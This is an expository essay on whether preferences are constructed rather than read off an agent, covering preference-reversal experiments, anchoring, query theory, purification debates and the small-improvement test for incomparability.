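# Preferences that must be constructed by reasoning rather than read off an agent

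## What a preference is and what it would mean to construct one

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which an agent, usually a person, ranks one thing above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and decision theorists use them to work out which choices are rational. Some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies her preferences. Most of this work assumes that the agent already has a ranking of her options, and that her choices and answers to questions reveal it.

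Since about the 1970s, psychologists who study decision making have gathered evidence against that assumption. *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), a collection of work from psychology, law, economics and philosophy, presents the rival view that people often have no ready ranking and put one together when someone asks. Several philosophers have reached a similar position by thinking about hard choices between very different goods. If they are right, this is a problem for anyone who tries to act on what other people want, such as an economist valuing a wetland, a doctor seeking consent to surgery or an engineer training an AI system on human judgments.

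### The basic vocabulary

The formal theory starts from a single relation. Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B". Theorists call this weak preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines two further relations from it:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: the agent finds A at least as good as B, and does not find B at least as good as A.
- Indifference, A ~ B: she finds each at least as good as the other.

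Theorists then usually impose two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both, so the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences that meet both conditions form a preference ordering, a single ranked list with ties allowed.

Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and is indifferent between tea and juice. By transitivity, we can infer that they prefer coffee to juice without asking them. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to ties, such as 2 for coffee and 1 for both tea and juice. Assigning 900 to coffee and −4 to both tea and juice would work just as well, because only the order of the numbers matters in this basic use. Making the size of the gaps between numbers meaningful requires further assumptions, normally about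 how the agent ranks gambles.

Suppose instead that the drinker has no view on how tea compares with juice. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would take whichever drink came with a free biscuit, and someone with no view might not. No utility function can now represent her preferences. It would give each drink a number, and either one number would be larger (a preference) or the two would be equal (indifference). Anyone who writes down a utility function for a person is therefore assuming that the person's preferences are complete.

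### Revealed and stated preference

Researchers have two main ways of finding out what people prefer, and *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, describes both. With revealed preference, analysts infer values from what people do. They compare house prices in areas with more and less green space, or add up the time and money that visitors spend to reach a site with free admission. With stated preference, they ask people what they would pay. *The Green Book* tells officials to rely on stated preference only where good revealed preference data is lacking, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent and may not reflect people's "true preferences".

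That last phrase assumes that the person has a true preference for the answer to reflect. Revealed preference depends on the same assumption, since a house price is evidence of what buyers value only if they valued it before they bid. Both methods also rely on procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. Slovic, in an earlier article also called *The Construction of Preference* (1995), points out that weight meets this condition, because the heavier of two objects comes out heavier whether you compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale.

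Some economists have tried to do without the premise. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest definition of this kind, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. This assumes no ranking in anyone's head. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the resulting relation is automatically complete as long as the agent picks something from every set. An arbitrary pick counts as much as one made from conviction. The completeness of preferences defined this way is therefore no evidence that people have complete preferences in the ordinary sense, which is the sense at issue in the dispute about construction.

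### A choice between two jobs

Suppose Nora has two job offers. One is at an insurance company and pays very well, but she expects to find it a little dull. The other is at a hospice and pays badly, but it seems to her the most worthwhile work she could do. She knows what both jobs involve. She readily ranks the insurer first on pay alone and the hospice first on meaning alone. Philosophers call rankings like these partial preferences, as opposed to a total preference, which takes everything into account. Nora cannot yet say which job she prefers, all things considered.

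This is a common problem. Slovic lists jobs and careers among the important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options for which people have no "master list" to consult.

In a 1990 article, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate what might be happening in such a case. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

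If people call their values as they see them, then values are like body temperature in that they exist and people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. Nora would then have a ranking of the two jobs that she has not yet read clearly. If people call their values as they are, they know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, and it is hard to see why Nora hesitates. On the last umpire's view, Nora has no ranking of the jobs until she answers. Tversky and Thaler thought this last view best fitted the research on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another.

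### Three claims that the joke runs together

An umpire's call settles the matter, and Nora's answer may settle nothing: she can tell a friend one thing on Monday and take it back on Tuesday. The joke also blurs what the last umpire means. He might mean that there is no fact about the pitch beforehand, or that the noise of the crowd sways him, or that his considered ruling creates the fact. Writers on constructed preference move between similar ideas, and it helps to keep them apart:

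1. Some preferences are missing. For some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent.
2. The question partly forms the answer. Equivalent ways of asking lead the same person to different rankings.
3. Reasoning can make a preference. An agent who deliberates may end up with a preference that her deliberation created and did not find.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman accepted that some preferences are missing, in 2015 emails that the economist Robert Sugden later published. Kahneman thought that people who give conflicting answers can often say which one better fits their "true self", typically the one they gave with a cool head and time to reflect. But he thought that for some problems the true self has no answer. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) records his example, a pair of questions that describe the same outcomes once as lives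 saved and once as lives lost. People who saw that they had answered the two differently were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt like the real one. Kahneman called this an informal observation, so it is weak evidence on its own. Walasek and Brown (2023) make the much broader argument that people have no general scale, of the kind a utility function describes, for valuing everything they choose between.

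A person can lack a preference even when the wording of a question doesn't affect her answer and reasoning doesn't help her form one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of a friend or the deaths of two acquaintances. She may be unable to say however the question is worded, even after a year's thought.

A question can also sway the answer of someone who already has a preference. The economist Charles Plott defended a view of this sort, the discovered preference hypothesis, in 1996. He held that people have coherent preferences, that unfamiliar tasks distort how they express them, and that with enough incentive and practice they arrive at choices that reflect them. Nora might then favour the insurer while at lunch with its recruiter and the hospice while at her own kitchen table, even though she had one ranking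 all along. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson raised a related objection. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply to his argument, Simonson held that many demonstrations of construction could result from the experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values.

So an unstable answer does not by itself show that the person had no preference. But Plott's general hypothesis has not done well. Sugden and several colleagues tested it and found that departures from standard theory often persisted after repeated practice with real incentives. Kahneman also objected to Plott's method of using psychology to explain only the deviations from rational choice. He compared it to studying optical illusions while assuming that accurate vision needs no explanation.

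The philosopher Robert Nozick stated the claim about reasoning most directly, writing in 1981 that reasons "do not come with previously assigned weights" and that a person assigns the weights in deciding. On this view, when Nora thinks about how much a good salary should count against worthwhile work, she is setting the weights rather than looking them up. This could be true even if, once she had thought it through, she gave the same answer however the question was worded. It could also be true of someone with no missing preferences. A woman of seventy might have formed a complete ranking by thinking hard about every choice she could face. Her ranking must have had gaps earlier, so the two claims are somewhat related, but its completeness today doesn't show how it was formed.

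The word "constructed" has obscured some of these differences. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven distinguish two senses of it in *Values and preferences* (2011). They argue that if it means that preferences vary with context, then all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of judgment and choice. If it means that people calculate their preferences while choosing, then many preferences are constructed, to a degree that depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

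Calculating a preference is still a weaker kind of construction than making one. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 does the work on the spot, but the answer was 391 before she began. If Nora had a fixed rate of exchange between money and meaning, she would be calculating her preference the same way. Nozick argues that she has no such rate until she settles on one.

### Discovery, change and the choice of means

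People can reason their way to a preference without constructing it in Nozick's sense. The closest such case is discovering a preference one already has. In *Reasoning in attitudes*, Dietrich and Staras (2022) distinguish reasoning about one's attitudes from reasoning in them. Nora reasons about her attitudes if she notices that her mood sinks whenever she pictures the insurer's office, and concludes that she probably prefers the hospice. Her conclusion is a belief about herself, which may be false. Reasoning in attitudes produces a new attitude, as in Dietrich and Staras's example: "Rather bike than walk. Rather walk than drive. So, rather bike than drive." In drawing that conclusion, the reasoner forms a preference for biking over driving rather than reporting one.

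Even so, her other preferences and transitivity already determined the result in the biking case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies gaps in a person's preferences by how they can be filled. Some can be filled in exactly one way, often because the person has a complete ranking that she has yet to uncover. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is then "genuinely undetermined" how the ranking will turn out. A few cannot be filled at all. Construction in the strong sense means filling a gap that allows several outcomes.

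That suggests a rough test, which is whether Nora would have chosen differently if she had deliberated just as carefully but weighed the considerations in a different order or talked to a different friend. If so, it is hard to see what she could have been discovering. If she would have chosen the hospice every time, she may have discovered a preference she already had, but good enough reasons might also lead someone with no prior preference to the same choice each time.

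A person can change a preference only if they already have one. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because he believes it prevents cavities may stop preferring it when he loses that belief, or he may simply tire of his usual mustard. Nora has no earlier ranking of the two jobs to abandon. If she names the insurer one week and the hospice the next, an observer may struggle to tell whether she has changed her mind, corrected a mistaken report or formed her first real preference. Her remark that she could not say yet is some evidence that she had no preference before, but people can be wrong about whether they have one.

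A person can also form a new preference by working out the means to a fixed end. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that a choice such as what to study at university rests on beliefs about where each course would lead and preferences among those outcomes. A student can use these to form a new preference between courses without changing what she ultimately cares about. If Nora's only aim were to retire at fifty, she would need a pension forecast and little reflection on what she values. Her choice is difficult because she has two aims and no settled view of how they trade off.

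Reasoning about means can also leave the choice open. Dietrich and Staras discuss a traveller who intends to visit Venice and believes that the boat and the train are the only ways there and equally good. Her reasoning can lead her to intend to take either one, but she can take the boat without ever coming to prefer it. Nora, too, may sign with the hospice when the deadline arrives and still be unable to say that she prefers it. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed for this in 1986, holding that an agent may stop deliberating and act while the conflict among her values remains unresolved.

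## Evidence that people form preferences while answering

Nobody can check whether Nora has a hidden ranking of her two job offers, but experimenters can learn more with simple gambles. They ask the same person about the same pair of bets in two ways that should give the same ranking, and see whether they do.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Take two bets that a roulette wheel with 36 numbers could settle:

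- The safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays. To find it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up:

- Safer bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) ≈ $3.86
- Riskier bet: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) ≈ $3.85

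The averages are almost the same, so a sensible person could prefer either bet. Suppose a player picks the safer one. She then says she would sell the safer bet for no less than $3.80 and the riskier bet for no less than $5.50. If those prices are accurate, she likes the safer bet exactly as much as $3.80 and the riskier bet exactly as much as $5.50. Since she would rather have $5.50 than $3.80, transitivity implies that she prefers the riskier bet. But she picked the safer one, so her preference has reversed.

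Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted preference reversals before testing for them. In earlier work, they had noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices people put on gambles depended mostly on the amounts of money involved. So they designed pairs of bets in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other offered more money.

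In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named a minimum selling price for each bet on its own. The bets were imaginary, and nobody played them. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher in only 6% of cases.

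The students did not seem indifferent, either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 for choices that their prices later contradicted and 3.06 for choices that their prices confirmed.

In the second experiment, 66 students gave buying prices for the bets in 49 pairs. Reversals fell to 51% and the opposite inconsistency rose to 27%. People ask for more when they sell than they offer when they buy, and this affected the riskier bets most. On average, sellers had priced those bets $3.56 above expected value, while buyers priced them 4 cents below it. The larger set of bets also let the experimenters test what influenced prices and choices. When the riskier bet's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the riskier bet higher, but the relative size of the prizes had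 no effect on which bet they chose (a correlation of −0.03). Differences in the possible losses strongly affected choices but had no such effect on prices.

For the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic recruited only 14 students. Each made every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the last round, and then played for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenters used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised in 1964. The student names a price, and a spin of a wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he plays it. If a bet is worth 400 points to him, asking for 500 could make him miss an offer of 450, and asking for 300 could make him sell for 350, so he does best to name 400. The reversal rate was 56%, against 11% for the opposite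 inconsistency.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used a model to test whether careless answers could produce these figures. In the model, each person truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The frequencies of the four combinations of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*). That product can't exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of *p* fits. Even at the closest value, *p* = 0.5, the model predicts that the two kinds of inconsistency will be equally common, whereas in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. This rules out random slips, but not errors that lean in one direction, such as a habit of asking too much for any bet with a big prize.

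The experimenters also interviewed the 11 students in the third experiment who had reversed, and pressed them to change an answer. Six did so after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenters showed them that their answers would lose them money, and two refused. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one such interview, the student had chosen the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points, the most it could pay, but his final price for the riskier bet was 550. He found the mismatch "kind of strange" but had "no qualms" about it.

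Lichtenstein then took him through a money pump, a series of trades in which anyone who sticks to such answers loses points every time it is repeated. He would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and sell that back for 401. He would then own neither bet and be 149 points poorer. The student saw the problem at once but couldn't find which of his answers was wrong. He still would not sell the riskier bet for 399 points, and he still would not be happier playing it than playing the safer one. Someone who had misreported a ranking he already had might be expected to recognise the mistake when shown it. However, this is only one student, under pressure from an interviewer, and most of the others did change their answers.

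### A casino and two sceptical economists

Students playing for small sums might not care enough to be consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore took the experiment to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where players staked their own money. A professional dealer ran it for ten weeks, and a full game took between one and four hours. Of the 44 people who finished at least one game, seven were dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. Results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a win of $83.50.

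When these players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher 10% of the time.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones. These help to exclude a dull explanation, that gamblers set high selling prices because they hope to drive a bargain or because they want to keep the bet and play it. Either motive would raise the price of an unfavourable bet too. In fact players reversed in the other direction. In 76% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier of two bad bets, they then priced it as the worse one, apparently because its large possible loss dominated the price. (Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out many of the unfavourable pairs, because players often priced one bet as good and the other as bad, so this figure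 is less secure than the 81%.)

Economists took notice in 1979, when David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Slovic, the two listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly.

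*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes experiments by Grether and Plott. They paid one group a flat $7 regardless of their answers and had another play or sell the bets for real. To stop winnings from changing people's attitude to risk during the experiment, they paid out on only one answer, picked at random at the end. With the flat fee, 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices people gave. With real stakes, which were supposed to remove the effect, the figure was 70%. In a further experiment, they asked for the exact sum that would leave the person indifferent between the bet and the money, avoiding the language of selling because it might trigger a bargaining instinct. This made little difference.

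Two more sceptical studies followed in 1982. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes and got the reversal rate down to 45%, compared with 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's data. Several earlier participants had told Robert Reilly that they hadn't believed the money was real, so he put $4 on each person's desk before starting. He also told some people the expected values of the bets. Reversals became less common but were still frequent.

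| Experiment | Stakes | Chose safer bet, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, Las Vegas, favourable bets | Own money | 81% | 10% |
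| Grether and Plott, flat fee | Imaginary | 56% | Few |
| Grether and Plott, incentives | Real | 70% | Few |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had made the choice named at the top of the column. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2016) found the usual pattern again. They also found that people took longer to make the choices that their prices later contradicted, which suggests that many of those choices were close calls.

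### How the question gets into the answer

A reversal could mean that the player's preferences run in a circle, or that her prices don't match what she would choose, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sure sum of money. Suppose the player who chose the safer bet, but priced it at $3.80 and the riskier bet at $5.50, must now choose between each bet and $4.50 in cash. If she takes the cash over the riskier bet, her price of $5.50 was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she takes the riskier bet over the cash and the cash over the safer bet, her choices run in a circle, because she has already taken the safer bet over the riskier one. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals involved a circle, and that nearly two thirds came from people overpricing the riskier bet.

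The likely reason is that prices and prizes are both sums of money. Someone pricing the riskier bet starts from $16 and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Psychologists call this the compatibility hypothesis, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested it by replacing the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

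Compatibility also predicts reversals between options that involve no gambling. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a straight choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Some economists had pointed out that the pricing procedure and the random draw for payment work as intended only if people satisfy the independence axiom, which concerns gambles. Someone who had a consistent ranking but violated that axiom could appear to reverse her preferences. Such a violation cannot explain this reversal, because both payments were certain.

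*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) gave a more general account, in which the weight a person puts on each attribute depends on the kind of answer she has to give. A small change in the weights can reverse her preference between the two bets. The safer bet's chance of winning is about 3.2 times as high, and the riskier bet's prize is 4 times as large. If she ignores the small losses and compares the bets by raising each ratio to the power of its weight, then with equal weights she favours the riskier bet, because the prize ratio is larger. If the chance of winning gets 60% of the weight, she favours the safer bet, since 3.2 to the power 0.6 is about 2.0 and 4 to the power 0.4 is about 1.7.

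In the best-known example from Tversky and his colleagues, people compared two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and limit annual deaths to 500, and the other would cost $12 million and limit them to 570. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. Tversky and his colleagues thought that choosing invites people to use a simple, defensible rule, which is to take the option that is better on the most important attribute. Filling in a number forces people to work out how much money they would trade for lives.

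Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that did not fit contingent weighting, which holds that the weights change with the task. They proposed that people keep the same scales for probability and payoff but combine them differently, roughly by adding when they rate how attractive a gamble is and by multiplying when they price it. For example, if one gamble scores 0.95 for likelihood and 0.3 for payoff, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8, adding puts the first ahead, by 1.25 to 1.20, but multiplying puts the second ahead, by 0.32 to 0.285. On this account, the partial evaluations are stable and only the overall ranking depends on the task. This is similar to Nora's case, since she had clear partial rankings but no overall one.

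Neither account explains much about how people value objects they know from memory, without a table of numbers. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory for such cases in 2007. They studied the familiar finding that people who have just received a coffee mug typically want about twice as much money to give it up as other people will forgo to get one. Query theory holds that a person values the mug by asking herself a series of questions, such as "why keep it?" and "why take the money?". Owners start with the mug's merits, and non-owners start with the money's. People recall more reasons in answer to the earlier question, and those reasons make it harder to recall answers to the later one.

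To test this, the experimenters had participants type each thought as it came to them. On a scale from 1 (every thought in favour of the mug comes first) to −1 (every such thought comes last), owners averaged 0.62 and non-owners 0.26. Stronger evidence came from having each group take up the questions in the order natural to the other, which made the gap in prices disappear. The experimenters also produced a similar gap among non-owners alone by changing which question came first. The theory depends on memory, so it doesn't directly explain reversals between bets whose odds are printed in front of the person.

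### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Each of these experiments revealed construction through an inconsistency, but *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) looked for it in people whose answers were consistent. Business students were shown a set of products, including wines, a trackball and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number as a price, said whether they would pay that much for each item, and then named the most they would pay. The digits are nearly random, so they carry no information about a keyboard's value. Yet students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

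Each student's answers, however, were almost entirely consistent with one another. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. In another of the six experiments, people said how much they would want to be paid for listening to an unpleasant noise. The amount depended on an arbitrary figure they had considered beforehand, but they asked for more when the noise would last longer.

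A utility function can fit a person's choices without describing what she wanted all along. It will fit if she buys more as the price falls, never contradicts herself and can't be money-pumped, and economists often treat this kind of order as the sign of a real preference. But suppose one student offers $10 for the trackball and $16 for the keyboard, and another offers $35 and $56. Both will pass every test of consistency from then on, though if they had swapped Social Security numbers, they might have swapped prices as well. Consistency tests compare a person's answers with each other, so they can't detect an arbitrary number that shifts all of them together. Detecting it requires varying the number between people, as this experiment did.

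The arbitrary part was the rate of exchange between goods and money. The students may well have preferred the better wine before anyone asked. But "the keyboard or $30?" is also a choice between two options, and many of these students seem not to have had a settled answer before they were asked.

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers argued that people sometimes don't even know whether an experience is good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. When the students later learned that the reading would be free, those who had been asked whether they would pay were much keener to go.

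Researchers dispute the size of these effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect across studies. The threefold difference in keyboard prices is therefore probably not typical. The logical point holds even if the effect is smaller, because any arbitrary influence that shifts all of a person's prices together leaves them as orderly as before.

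### Does practice uncover a preference?

Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, these results could reflect the participants' inexperience. Some good evidence supports this view. Slovic notes that Chu and Chu in 1990, and then Cox and Grether, eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In an early study by Harold Lindman that Braga describes, prices had moved closer to choices by the sixth time people did the task. When Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained people thoroughly in how the pricing procedure worked, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs vanished.

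People who are penalised for inconsistency learn to be consistent, but there is more than one way to do that. The student in the interview could have stopped his losses from the money pump either by lowering a price or by changing his choice. The experiments would support discovery only if they showed that practice leads people to preferences they already had. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people's bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the market price from earlier rounds. Other people's bids are no guide to how much you like a gamble, so this looks more like shaping than discovery. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could remove the usual reversals and create new ones in the opposite direction. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) found that the gap between buying and selling prices came back when they used Plott and Zeiler's procedures with lottery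 tickets. Ariely and colleagues found that the influence of arbitrary numbers did not shrink as people got to know the product.

So practice helps with some mistakes, particularly misunderstandings of the task, but it doesn't seem to reliably lead people to a single ranking they already had.

### Tastes that come before the question

Itamar Simonson's objection is harder to dismiss, partly because he concedes a good deal. In his 2008 article "Will I like a 'medium' pillow?", he argued that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like some things and dislike others, which may extend even to products they have never come across. Someone who has never tried a medium pillow can't tell you whether she wants one, but she may already be disposed to love it, and the wording of a question won't change that disposition.

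Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets in their experiments so that neither bet in a pair had an obvious advantage. If they had offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 against an 11/36 chance of winning $5, few people would have reversed their preference. High reversal rates in matched pairs are therefore weak evidence of how often people lack a preference in daily life, where in many choices one option is clearly better.

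But being disposed to enjoy something is different from ranking it against other things. The sleeper's body may determine which pillow she will find comfortable, but not how much money that comfort is worth to her or whether she would rather have a better pillow or a better lamp. Nora may be certain to enjoy both the hospice's sense of purpose and the insurer's salary, yet have no view about how much of one she would give up for the other. Inherent tastes limit which preferences people can construct, but they may still allow many different ones when two options are close or very different in kind.

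### A true preference under the errors

Many economists who accept the experimental results still assume that people have true preferences. They treat the influence of framing or response format as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification" in a 2016 critique. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves once wrote in this way, worrying in their casino report that people fall back on strategies that do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". By 1995 Slovic doubted that people always have such a system.

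Purification works well enough when one can name the mistake. One student in the 1971 experiment tried to defend his price for a bet by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". He had overlooked something he agreed was relevant, so it makes sense to correct for that.

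The mistake is harder to find in the road safety case. People who chose the programme that saved more lives had seen all the figures, and people whose answers implied the opposite preference had seen all but the one they supplied. To purify these answers, an economist must decide which task reveals what people really think about lives and money, and the experiments don't show which one does. As Slovic points out, calling the riskier bet "overpriced" means only that price and choice disagree, not that the choice was the true preference.

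Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a person who knows everything about cake and fruit and reasons without error. He eats in a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever dessert is at the front. He might still feel more like cake on days when the cake is at the front, even though he has no false belief or bad inference to correct. They argue that purification assumes a perfectly coherent agent inside each person, and that psychologists have not explained how such an agent would arrive at its coherent preferences. Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in any inner agent. This is a fair defence of correcting mistakes one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that a complete ranking will remain once all the mistakes are gone.

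### No opinion at all

Perhaps the participants had no opinion and said something to be polite. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about American voters in 1964. He compared the answers that the same people gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some questions many of them switched sides and then switched back. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two. They didn't on a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The pattern fitted a population in which some people had firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Converse called these random answers non-attitudes.

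Random answers can't explain preference reversals. They would produce as many inconsistencies of one kind as of the other, but the ratio in the first experiment was more than ten to one. Someone answering at random would also be unlikely to choose the same bet three times in a row, as the student in the transcript did.

Still, Converse's view is closer to construction than to the standard theory, because he also denied that people always have a preference to report. But his view leaves out the structure in the answers. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman combined the two ideas in 1992. They proposed that most people hold a mix of considerations on any political issue and answer a survey from whichever ones happen to be on their minds. A person might then give different answers in different years without either being random or insincere. This resembles query theory's account of the mug, and it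 fits the gambling data better than pure noise does. Critics of Converse, beginning with Christopher Achen in 1975, argued that vague questions caused much of the instability he found, so it is unclear how many of his voters had no opinion.

### Cues and reasons

The experiments are strong evidence that the way a question is asked partly forms the answer, and reasonable evidence that people often had no settled ranking beforehand. They are much weaker evidence for Nozick's idea that a person can reason her way to a preference. A student who starts from $16 and adjusts downwards is forming an evaluation on the spot, but he isn't thinking about what money and risk mean to him. Similarly, a Social Security number isn't a reason to pay more for a keyboard, and the students would surely have denied that it was their reason.

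In some of the results, people do choose for reasons. In a 1975 study that Slovic describes, participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as a faster typist and a more accurate one, until the two were equal in value. When they had to choose between the equated options in a later session, they tended to take whichever was better on the attribute they thought more important. Slovic suggested that they did so because such a choice is easy to justify. Here a consideration that the person endorses breaks a tie. But relying on the most defensible consideration is a shortcut, and the road safety answers show that the same people might drop it when the question takes another form.

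To show that people construct preferences by reasoning, an experiment would need them to weigh the conflicting considerations, arrive at a ranking and then keep to it when asked in a different way. The 1971 interviews come closest, but they end too early. When Lichtenstein asked the student which of his three answers he would change, the student said he would have to think about it for a lot longer.

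## Incomplete preferences and how they differ from indifference and ignorance

The student in that interview may have had no ranking of the two bets that he could be right or wrong about. If so, he found neither bet at least as good as the other, so they were incomparable for him. In symbols, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, whereas indifference requires both. An agent's preferences are incomplete if at least one pair of options is incomparable for her.

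Incomparability and indifference can look alike from the outside, since a person may shrug or toss a coin in either case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley. If the trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, you have no reason to care which. When the choice is between your mother and 1,000 other people, you have very strong reasons on both sides and may still be unable to decide.

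### The small improvement test

Suppose an agent prefers neither A nor B. To find out whether she is indifferent, offer her A+, a slightly better version of A that she definitely prefers to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, the following would hold:

1. She finds A at least as good as B, because she is indifferent.
2. She finds A+ at least as good as A, because she prefers it. By transitivity, she finds A+ at least as good as B.
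3. She does not find B at least as good as A+. If she did, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, and she would not strictly prefer A+ to A.
4. So she strictly prefers A+ to B.

An agent who is indifferent between A and B must therefore prefer A+ to B. If an agent has no preference between A and B but doesn't prefer A+ to B, then she is not indifferent between A and B, and they are incomparable for her.

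Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. Suppose he prefers neither option, then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If he had been indifferent, he should now leave his mother and join. Wang thinks he would still have no preference, even if he clearly understood the improvement. This thought experiment relies on our sense of how such a person would respond, but it is hard to believe that a slightly more useful posting would decide the question.

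The test can give the wrong result when people are inattentive. Someone might notice an extra £5 a month when she compares two versions of the same job, but overlook it when she compares either version with a different job. Her indifference would then violate transitivity, and the test would wrongly indicate incomparability. A substantial improvement that fails to settle the choice is therefore better evidence of incomparability than a trivial one.

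According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz made it well known in 1986 with the example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

### Representing the gaps with several utility functions

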